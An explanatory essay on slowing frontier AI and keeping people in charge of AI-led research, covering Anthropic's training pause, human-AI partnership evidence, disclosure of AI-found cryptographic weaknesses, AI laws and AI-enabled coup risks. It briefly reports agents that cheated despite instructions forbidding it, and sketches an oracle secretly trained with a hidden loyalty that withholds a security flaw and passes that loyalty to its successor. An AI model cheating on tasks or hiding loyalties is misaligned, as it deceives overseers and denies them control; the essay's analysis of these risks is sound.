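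Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), this let the company move staff to security and monitoring, who found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety and security weren't good enough by January. The newspaper also reports METR's finding that the loop he wants to slow, in which AI helps improve AI, was already making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast.

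Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining is long commercially, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a remark by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). But the pause may have little effect on when dangerous systems arrive. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland considers this estimate slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, so much of the progress isn't lost.

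The 14-day wait has a larger estimated effect if developers repeat it for every new model. It would then postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

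The total delay is shorter than the total waiting time because the previous model keeps working during each wait. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the last. During a 14-day wait, the old model does what the new one would have done in about 11.7 days, so the wait delays research by a little over two days. Over six generations, the delay adds up to two weeks. If each new model doubled the speed of research, each wait would delay it by seven days. A waiting period therefore slows the loop most when the loop is moving fastest, which is useful in a safety measure.

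In August, OpenAI limited its Astra models to more secure computers after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power that researchers used for Astra experiments fell by 59% in the following week, but their use of other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the decline. A rule that covers only the newest model will probably have a similar result unless it also limits the computing power available for making models more capable.

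Critics think Anthropic's measures are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared Amodei's earlier proposals to driving near a cliff in thick fog at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 90, but changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. Lifland welcomes the wait as practice but believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to negotiate that slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

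How much any wait helps also depends on what people do during it. A reviewer who spends eight hours on each paper can read ten in two working weeks, while the system that Pal and Mueller studied would write roughly 134 in the same 14 days.

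## Partnership between human and AI researchers

Reviewers can hardly keep up with an AI's research if they see it only after it is finished. Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, both researchers at Meta, proposed in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) that people work alongside AI from the start. They call this co-improvement and offer it as an alternative to AI that improves itself without people.

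Human and AI researchers first look at where current AI systems fail and agree on a goal. They build a test to measure progress towards it, suggest methods, and design and run experiments. The AI then helps analyse the results by examining far more individual failures than people could, and the researchers use the findings to plan the next round. They would use the same cycle to develop safety methods and the values that future systems should follow.

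Weston and Foerster expect partnership to be faster than AI self-improvement because people and AI are still good at different things. Major advances have usually needed both new data and a new method, as when researchers trained a neural network called AlexNet on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures. People tried many approaches that failed before finding such combinations, so an AI partner that helped them search would save time. Developers have made models much better at coding by concentrating on it, and could do the same for collaboration. The partnership should also be safer, because people could correct its direction at every step. A system left to "solve AI" by itself might settle on a solution that ignored what people need.

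The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. It describes nearly every stage as joint work and does not specify which partner does what. The argument about speed assumes AI cannot yet do research well by itself, which has become less true. In Anthropic's experiment with weak teachers, the agents far outperformed the human researchers, although they still benefited from the starting directions people gave them.

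Weston and Foerster accept that AI will outpace people at more and more tasks, but they want people to be "always a necessary, but maximally augmented, part" of decisions. They may be predicting that research will go worse without people, which could stop being true, or proposing a rule that people should take part even when research would go better without them, which somebody would have to enforce.

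### Autonomy that varies by field

Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues (2026), in *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence*, recommend "graded autonomy" instead. AI would work independently where data are plentiful and mistakes do little harm, while people would still interpret the results in other fields. People could set the broad questions and leave AI to run the smaller cycles of hypothesis, experiment and evaluation. At the cancer institute, people might decide to study why tumours become resistant to chemotherapy. The AI would then choose compounds and test them on cell cultures by itself, but doctors would stay closely involved once patients were taking the drug.

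Graded autonomy is easier to sustain than co-improvement because an institute gives up less speed. But people would stop following the early experiments, which largely determine which drugs reach a trial. The limit on what AI may do without human involvement would also move as AI improved.

To compare a team with either partner working alone, Zenil and colleagues give a formula for the time it needs:

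*T*<sub>H+M</sub> = *T*<sub>H</sub> + *T*<sub>M</sub> + *C*<sub>int</sub>

Here *T*<sub>H</sub> is the human time, *T*<sub>M</sub> is the machine time and *C*<sub>int</sub> is the time they spend coordinating, including the time people need to interpret the AI's results. The team saves time only if it finishes sooner than the faster partner would alone. The formula therefore makes sense only if *T*<sub>H</sub> and *T*<sub>M</sub> cover each partner's share of the work. If they were the times each partner would need to do all the work alone, their sum would always be longer than either, and the team could never save time.

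Suppose an AI needs ten days to find a promising compound alone. A chemist spends one day ruling out groups of compounds she knows are useless, which cuts the AI's work to six days. If coordination takes two days, the team finishes in nine, a day sooner than the AI would have alone. If coordination takes four, the team needs eleven days, and the AI would have been faster without her. Zenil and colleagues expect coordination to take little time in fields such as materials design, but to take up most of a project's time in medicine and social science.

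### How a less accurate partner can help

The chemist might still be worth a delay if she made the answers more accurate. Suppose the institute's AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, the chemist is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 76% of questions and both wrong on 1%. They disagree on the other 23%, and the AI is right on 83% of those. If the chemist has the final say and correctly settles a share *q* of the disagreements, the team's accuracy is 0.76 + 0.23*q*.

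| How the chemist settles disagreements | Share she settles correctly | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 17% | 80% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 87.5% |
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 83% | 95% |
| Usually knows which of them is right | 90% | 96.7% |
| Always knows which of them is right | 100% | 99% |

The human researcher improves on the AI only if she settles more than 83% of their disagreements correctly. Settling all of them correctly would raise accuracy four percentage points above the AI's alone, while always trusting herself would lower it by fifteen. The possible gain also shrinks as the AI improves. If the AI were right 99% of the time, she could add at most 0.8 points. She could add nothing if she also missed every question the AI missed.

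She can help much more if she doesn't have to settle the disagreements herself. If the institute ran a reliable laboratory test whenever she and the AI disagreed, it would test 23% of the questions and correct 80% of the AI's errors, which would raise the accuracy to 99%. Testing a random 23% would correct only 23% of the errors. A person who is a poor judge of the AI's answers can therefore still be good at identifying which ones to test. But she has to give her own answer before she sees the AI's, and the method doesn't work for questions that nobody can test.

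### How chess teams lost their lead

Chess is the best-known case of a human-computer partnership that outperformed computers alone for a time. Garry Kasparov introduced the idea in 1998, a year after he lost a match to Deep Blue. In 2005, two amateurs who were skilled with chess software won a tournament that included grandmasters using computers.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances by teams of humans and computers between 2005 and 2008 with 849 by computers playing alone. It uses a stronger program from 2013 to judge the moves. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the move this program rated best, but they did not quite match the computers when ranked by the average size of their errors. The teams were therefore very strong, but even in their best years, whether they beat the computers depended on the measure.

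By 2017, a program playing alone had won a freestyle chess tournament in which the best human-computer team came third. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the person's main job had been to decide which program to follow when several recommended different moves. The programs then became so strong that having a person choose between them no longer helped. Choosing became useful again when developers built strong programs that worked on quite different principles, but by then another program made the choice instead of a person.

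Chess players lost even the job of settling disagreements. People may keep that job longer in research, because it can take years to learn which of two theories was right, whereas developers can collect millions of chess examples with clear results.

### Experiments with people and AI

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combines 370 results from 106 experiments. It reports differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

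In one of these experiments, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with its advice 90%. If errors were independent and people kept every answer on which they and the AI agreed, they settled about 60% of disagreements correctly on hotel reviews, where always accepting the AI's answer would have achieved 69%. Under the same assumptions, they settled 86% correctly on birds, where always trusting themselves would have achieved 61%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

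Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, but the type of task did. Combining people with AI reduced performance when they had to choose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (*g* = 0.19) but not statistically distinguishable from zero. A research partnership may therefore work better for developing ideas than for judging finished answers.

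These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so the AI was much weaker than today's. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice. Only three experiments assigned each partner separate parts of the task in advance. Their average gain was small and could have been due to chance, so there is little evidence for or against the division of labour that Zenil and colleagues recommend.

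Later medical trials show a similar pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. They scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. AI support was more useful in a Swedish breast screening trial with more than 100,000 women. It raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. But the trial compared AI support only with the usual reading by two radiologists, not with AI working alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added.

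### Whether people lose their skills

A human partner can contribute less over time if working with AI weakens her own ability. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises how Budzyń and colleagues studied this among 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examine the bowel with a camera. Four clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI.

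The drop is large for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience, but the AI may not have caused all of it. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier.

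*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before using the AI and in 30.0% after stopping. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI. Their rate without it was then 36.3%, which did not differ significantly from their starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients. Some of them did very few examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

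The two results are compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once people stop using the AI. Another study they cite found that doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when AI was marking growths for them, which could explain a temporary effect. Even a temporary effect would matter to an institute that used its oracle every day, because its scientists would never have a break to recover.

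All these doctors had also learned the procedure before they had the AI, so neither study can show what would happen to scientists who trained with an oracle and never worked without one.

### Staying in charge on paper

People can lose influence over research without giving up any formal authority, for example through habit. If an AI is right 99% of the time and the chemist 80%, the AI is right in 96% of their disagreements, so she might sensibly learn to approve everything. The institute would then learn nothing about the answer from her signature, and she would be slow to notice if the AI became less reliable on a new kind of question.

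Expertise doesn't prevent people from following AI when it is wrong. In an experiment that Zenil and colleagues describe, experienced radiologists read 82% of mammograms correctly, but only 45.5% when an AI gave them a wrong suggestion. Sánchez reports that doctors followed mistaken AI advice even after they had been trained to use AI critically.

Competition can reduce people's influence even if every reviewer stays alert. Suppose two companies do equal amounts of research. One keeps its human reviewers and grows by 10% a year, while the other drops them and grows by 20%. After ten years, the second company does about 70% of the pair's research. Nobody at the first company has lost authority, but people review only about 30% of the research, down from half.

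*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that pressures like this could permanently deprive humanity of control, even if no AI tried to seize power. It points out that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on people's work. If AI did the work, a government could get its tax revenue from AI companies and would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

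The argument also applies to science. An institute that wants to make a poison currently needs chemists, who can refuse, resign or go to the newspapers. With a research oracle and robots, it might need only one willing manager. Graded autonomy would remove this protection wherever it let people step back from the work, even if a committee still chose the broad questions.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to invest less in skills that they think AI will soon replace. If students avoid chemistry for this reason, the institute could run short of people able to challenge its AI while the AI is still not good enough to do without them. That shortage would push the institute to automate sooner.

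Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account treats society as too passive. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include how each change encourages the next but leave out how people resist. He cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door that people can choose not to enter. He expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems exist, because people will react to what they believe is coming.

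Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and organise, and they answer that companies which profit from replacing people could spend the money on influencing politics and public opinion, making resistance harder. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement supports both sides, because employees of AI companies objected publicly, as Jedlička would expect, but also doubted that anyone could easily slow down alone. Resistance is therefore likely, but it will protect human reviewers only if it leads to rules that also bind the companies that would otherwise drop those reviewers.

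### Aims that accuracy cannot settle

People might have a permanent place in research even if their input made every prediction worse. Suppose one drug would give a patient ten more months of life with constant nausea, and another seven more months with hardly any. An oracle could forecast both outcomes more accurately than her doctor, but its forecasts wouldn't determine which outcome was better for her. The calculation with the 95% and 80% partners doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the correct answer doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Even if the oracle could usually predict her choice, she would have good reason to make it herself.

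A patient's claim to choose her own treatment is a stronger basis for human involvement than the present weaknesses of AI, because better models will not weaken it. *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Eren and Perez, 2025) argues that "at this time" AI must not replace human judgment in peer review, ethical evaluation and the validation of results. It also calls for independent committees to review experiments run by AI, and for people to be able to override the system. But part of its case is that current models reason unreliably on complex problems, and that part will weaken as models improve.

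Scientists may also want an understanding that correct answers don't provide. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment in particle physics and every chemical reaction. They say scientists would still want to understand how it did so. They draw on the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand a theory if they can recognise its typical consequences without doing the exact calculations.

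Krenn's group used this idea to design Theseus, a program that invents experiments in quantum optics. Physicists had often needed weeks to work out why a computer's design worked. Theseus draws each design as a simple graph and removes every unnecessary part, so people can usually see at once how it works. The physicists recognised a general principle in one such solution and applied it to more complicated cases. An AI built this way helps people ask the next question, which is close to what Weston and Foerster hope for.

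People have a harder time staying in charge of research aims if they take no part in the science. Jedlička's *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes research in which the scientist does little more than define the objective, prompt the AI and supervise it. But an objective such as "find a better treatment for pancreatic cancer" leaves most of the value judgments open. Somebody has to decide whether the trial measures nausea as well as survival, how much risk is acceptable, and whether to enrol frail patients. If the AI makes these decisions while designing the trial, patients may never learn that a drug with fewer side effects was possible.

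## Who decides what is asked and what is done with the answers

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography lets a hospital send a patient's records so that only the intended recipient can read them. Much of it depends on mathematical problems that seemed to take far too long for any computer to solve. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), the companies did not name the weak methods or say how or exactly when they had found the weaknesses.

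The companies told the US government first. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks had been going on since the summer. The companies informed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and breaks other countries' codes. They also consulted the government closely about what to tell the public and when.

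On December 2, three US agencies said in a statement published by the NSA that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) lists eight companies that backed a faster move, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft.

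Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and said there was no immediate threat. When journalists asked who had made it and why the details were secret, he said those questions were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Although Britain is a close ally and had confirmed the discovery, it left the decision about publishing it to the Americans.

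Most of the people who rely on the cryptography had no say. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that the experts who know the details are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke. The US standards agency, NIST, named no algorithms. Banks, hospitals and other governments had to plan from hints. In one post, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the head of the internet company Cloudflare advised readers to assume that the two most common kinds of web encryption were affected.

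Soghoian also reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that P-256, a widely used method, was "broken". Cryptographers can call a method broken when an attack is faster than its designers intended, even if nobody could carry it out. P-256 was designed to take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps to defeat. An attack that needed only 2<sup>110</sup> would still take about 41 million years at a billion billion steps a second. If a further improvement cut that to 2<sup>80</sup> steps, the attack would take two weeks. A hospital deciding how urgently to replace its systems would want to know how close anyone is to the two-week attack.

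### What the companies' answer left undecided

These companies had most of the powers needed to direct a research oracle. They chose to test the models on cryptography, experts confirmed the results, and the companies could stop the work. But confirming that a weakness is real does not settle who should hear about it, how soon, or whether a spy agency may exploit it. A decision on those questions is legitimate only if the people it affects have some reason to accept it, even if they would have chosen differently. They have one if the decision-makers have authority to act for them and follow rules that others can challenge.

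Reasonable people could disagree about when to warn hospitals. Suppose that hospitals need 18 months after a warning to replace their cryptography, and that a hostile state would find the same weakness on its own in 24 months. An immediate warning leaves six months to spare. If the companies keep quiet for nine months, the hospitals finish three months too late. But the hostile state would also learn from a warning that there is something to find. If that shortened its search to 15 months, even an immediate warning would leave the hospitals exposed for three months. Whoever decides when to warn has to guess the hostile state's speed on behalf of millions of patients. The new cryptography also can't protect messages an adversary has already recorded and hopes to decrypt later.

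Someone who finds an ordinary software flaw usually tells the software's maker, waits for a fix, and then publishes. This works less well for a weakness in the mathematics of cryptography, because thousands of organisations may have to replace the same method and no one company can do it for them. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover mathematical attacks of this kind. He argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in any decision to keep such a weakness secret.

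The NSA has a conflict of interest because an agency that intercepts messages benefits from knowing about a weakness that nobody else knows about. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information could answer. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its public warning sooner than even the companies expected, which is some evidence in the agency's favour.

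Anthropic had published less dangerous findings in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described one attack on a proposed signature method and another on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication helped cryptographers without endangering anybody. Researchers doing this sort of work may therefore not know, when they ask a question, whether the answer will be safe to publish.

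### What current laws reach

Most US government action on advanced AI has concerned the release of models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

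Early access helps officials judge what a model can do, and the export controls gave them the power to stop one, but neither lets them decide what it is asked. A framework tied to release also wouldn't apply to a research oracle that a company kept for its own use. The government's informal influence may extend further. VandeHei reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Outsiders therefore have little way to tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its developer.

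California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering an oracle used only inside the company that built it. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally, and to send the state summaries of how they assess these internal risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. These rules help outsiders judge a company's precautions, but they don't require the company to disclose the questions its staff ask or to get anyone's approval for them.

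The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves a gap. It covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A manager who used an oracle's answer to direct an attack on a bank would be committing a crime, but the company might not have to plan for such an attack, because a person was in charge throughout.

New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law but requires incident reports within 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company covered. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls it the first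 state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028. Both laws mainly give outsiders more power to judge what developers do. But an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework will find nothing wrong if the framework doesn't limit who may use the company's oracle or what they may ask it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act gives people more direct control over individual answers by requiring that those overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. It gives these powers to the organisation using the system, not to the public. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely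 for scientific research, so Article 14 might not cover an oracle that discovers a drug, although it could cover a hospital device that recommends doses of that drug.

None of these laws governs the questions a company asks its own model, and none includes anything like the public vote on questions that Armstrong and colleagues proposed in 2012. The closest are rules the NSA is considering for cryptography. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, describes proposals to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, limit what commercial users can do, and give the NSA a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

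The sources also told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, and that Anthropic's pause began in October. In *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, Barrett (2026) reports that the agency disputes such accounts. If the sources are right, officials got companies to stop pursuing a line of scientific questions, and the public didn't learn of it until weeks later.

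In October, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force on advanced AI. Trump said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This could tell officials what more people want, but it gives none of those groups a vote.

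### Microsoft's rule that a model should rather fail than disobey

Companies can also write rules for the model itself. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If the national cancer institute told such a model to find a drug without using a certain patient database, and the model could not find a drug without it, the model should report failure.

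This addresses a real fault, but many of Vaid's agents cheated even though their instructions forbade it. The value of Microsoft's code therefore depends on whether training can make models follow it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

The code mainly strengthens the power to stop a system. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, similarly recommended that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, October 2026). The company still decides who is authorised. Ranking human control first settles a conflict between a person and a model, but it gives the model no guidance when the institute's director wants to hide a drug's side effects and its chief doctor wants to publish them.

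### How an obedient oracle could concentrate power

A perfectly obedient model could strengthen the director's position, since it would never refuse an order or tell a journalist. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize a country have always needed the help of many others, including soldiers, officials and technicians, and such plans often fail because too many of those people refuse. If AI can do their work, a small group could seize power without them.

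Davidson and colleagues identify three main dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Somebody could build a hidden loyalty into a system that appears to serve everyone. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at tasks such as designing weapons, planning and hacking.

The most obvious danger with a research oracle is exclusive access, because its owner can use it for months before anyone else has anything similar. The length of task that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a company that kept its best model to itself for six months could complete tasks about three times as long as its competitors' customers could, and after a year about ten times as long. Even a short lead could be dangerous if the company used the model to find a weakness in everyone else's computers.

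A hidden loyalty would be harder to notice in an oracle than in an agent. Suppose an executive secretly trains the oracle to favour him. It might answer medical questions correctly for everyone but fail to report one flaw whenever staff asked it to check the company's security. The staff would see a good record with an occasional mistake. If they used it to help train its successor, the oracle could pass on its loyalty.

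An oracle also has an advantage over other kinds of AI, which is that it can't command troops or run a ministry. Its owner still needs people or machines to carry out its plans, and the people can refuse. How much protection this gives depends on what else the owner has. A weapon design is of little use to someone without a factory, while a method for breaking into bank accounts might need only a computer and one operator. Davidson and colleagues have no examples of coups aided by AI to draw on, so they argue from the history of coups and from forecasts of what AI will be able to do. The probability of such a coup is therefore very uncertain, but a successful one could be hard to reverse.

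They recommend that developers forbid models from helping with coups, have auditors look for hidden loyalties, tell outsiders how they are using their computing power, and share powerful capabilities with several independent groups. The first recommendation would require models to refuse some orders from their own developers. This is compatible with Microsoft's rule about accepting shutdown, because a model can refuse to design a weapon and still let people switch it off.

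An unalterable log of the questions would help too. If a board outside the cancer institute could read the log of its oracle, a director who asked for a poison would have to expect the board to find out. A company's log would contain trade secrets, so its readers would have to keep most of it confidential. Readers would discover misuse only after the oracle had answered, but people planning a coup usually need more than one answer, so they might be discovered before they had them all.

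### The case for leaving dangerous findings with their finders

Sharing access widely reduces the danger of one group dominating the others but increases the danger that somebody will use or publish a harmful finding. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described part of this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If several groups can each act alone, the group that most overestimates the benefits of acting determines the outcome. Suppose five companies know how to break a common encryption method, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%.

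This is a strong reason to keep the details among a few people who consult each other first, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the government. They also argue that testing models for such abilities before release gives defenders time. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. If a hostile state is a year behind and the company never asks the question, everyone would have a year less to prepare.

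Another argument for private control is that government control may be worse. If every dangerous finding went first to the NSA, one agency would hold all of them, along with the legal powers and secrecy of a government. Independent companies can at least object in public or go to court. But The Jerusalem Post reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to decide how companies conduct code-breaking research and who sees the results. He called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has a strong interest in it. That interest can also bias the government's decisions, and the US government's attempt to control encryption in the 1990s failed.

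Companies have interests too. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, while under the British timetable even the highest-priority systems have until the end of 2030. AI companies can probably change their systems faster than a national health service can, but they also knew for months that they had a reason to hurry, and the health service's suppliers did not know. Advance knowledge can also be worth money, as bitcoin's sharp fall after the public warning showed.

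The case for private control is therefore good for the finding but much weaker for the rules about handling it. A government could publish who must hear about a dangerous result, how long they may keep it secret, and who reviews an extension, without revealing any mathematics. Judges and legislators already review some secret intelligence work. A similar panel could include cryptographers and hospital representatives with security clearances. Its members would have to keep the method secret but could tell the public whether they agreed with the decision.

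### Decisions that cannot wait for a superintelligence

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that people should not rely on postponing these arguments until they have built a trustworthy oracle and can ask it how to govern its use. They expect AI that speeds up research to produce perhaps a century of technological progress in a few years. New weapons, new ways to hold on to power and disputes over the resources of space could then arrive in quick succession.

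MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people could leave many of these problems to later AI systems, which would solve them better. But some problems will arrive before those systems do, and some early choices will be hard to reverse. Political decision-making usually doesn't speed up when technology does. The Manhattan Project took about three years to build an atomic bomb. If research went ten times faster, it would take less than four months, and many parliamentary inquiries take longer than that.

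Early decisions also determine who gets to ask the superintelligence for advice. Suppose one company owns the only sufficiently capable oracle, and the honest answer to "Who should control you?" is an international body. The company's directors could decline to ask, ask a narrower question, or ignore the answer. Companies and countries are easier to persuade to share control while several of them could still lose the race, because each would benefit from a guaranteed share. Once one of them has won, it has much less reason to agree.

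One objection to writing rules now is that people understand the technology poorly and may write bad rules that last. A ban on asking AI about cryptography could stop both attackers' customers and defenders, and nobody yet knows which side would lose more. Rules that expire after two years unless legislators renew them would limit the damage. But if legislators wait, agencies may set rules themselves. If the NSA adopts the clearances it is considering, its officials will choose who may ask these models the most sensitive cryptographic questions, and people without clearance will find it hard to gather evidence for changing the system.
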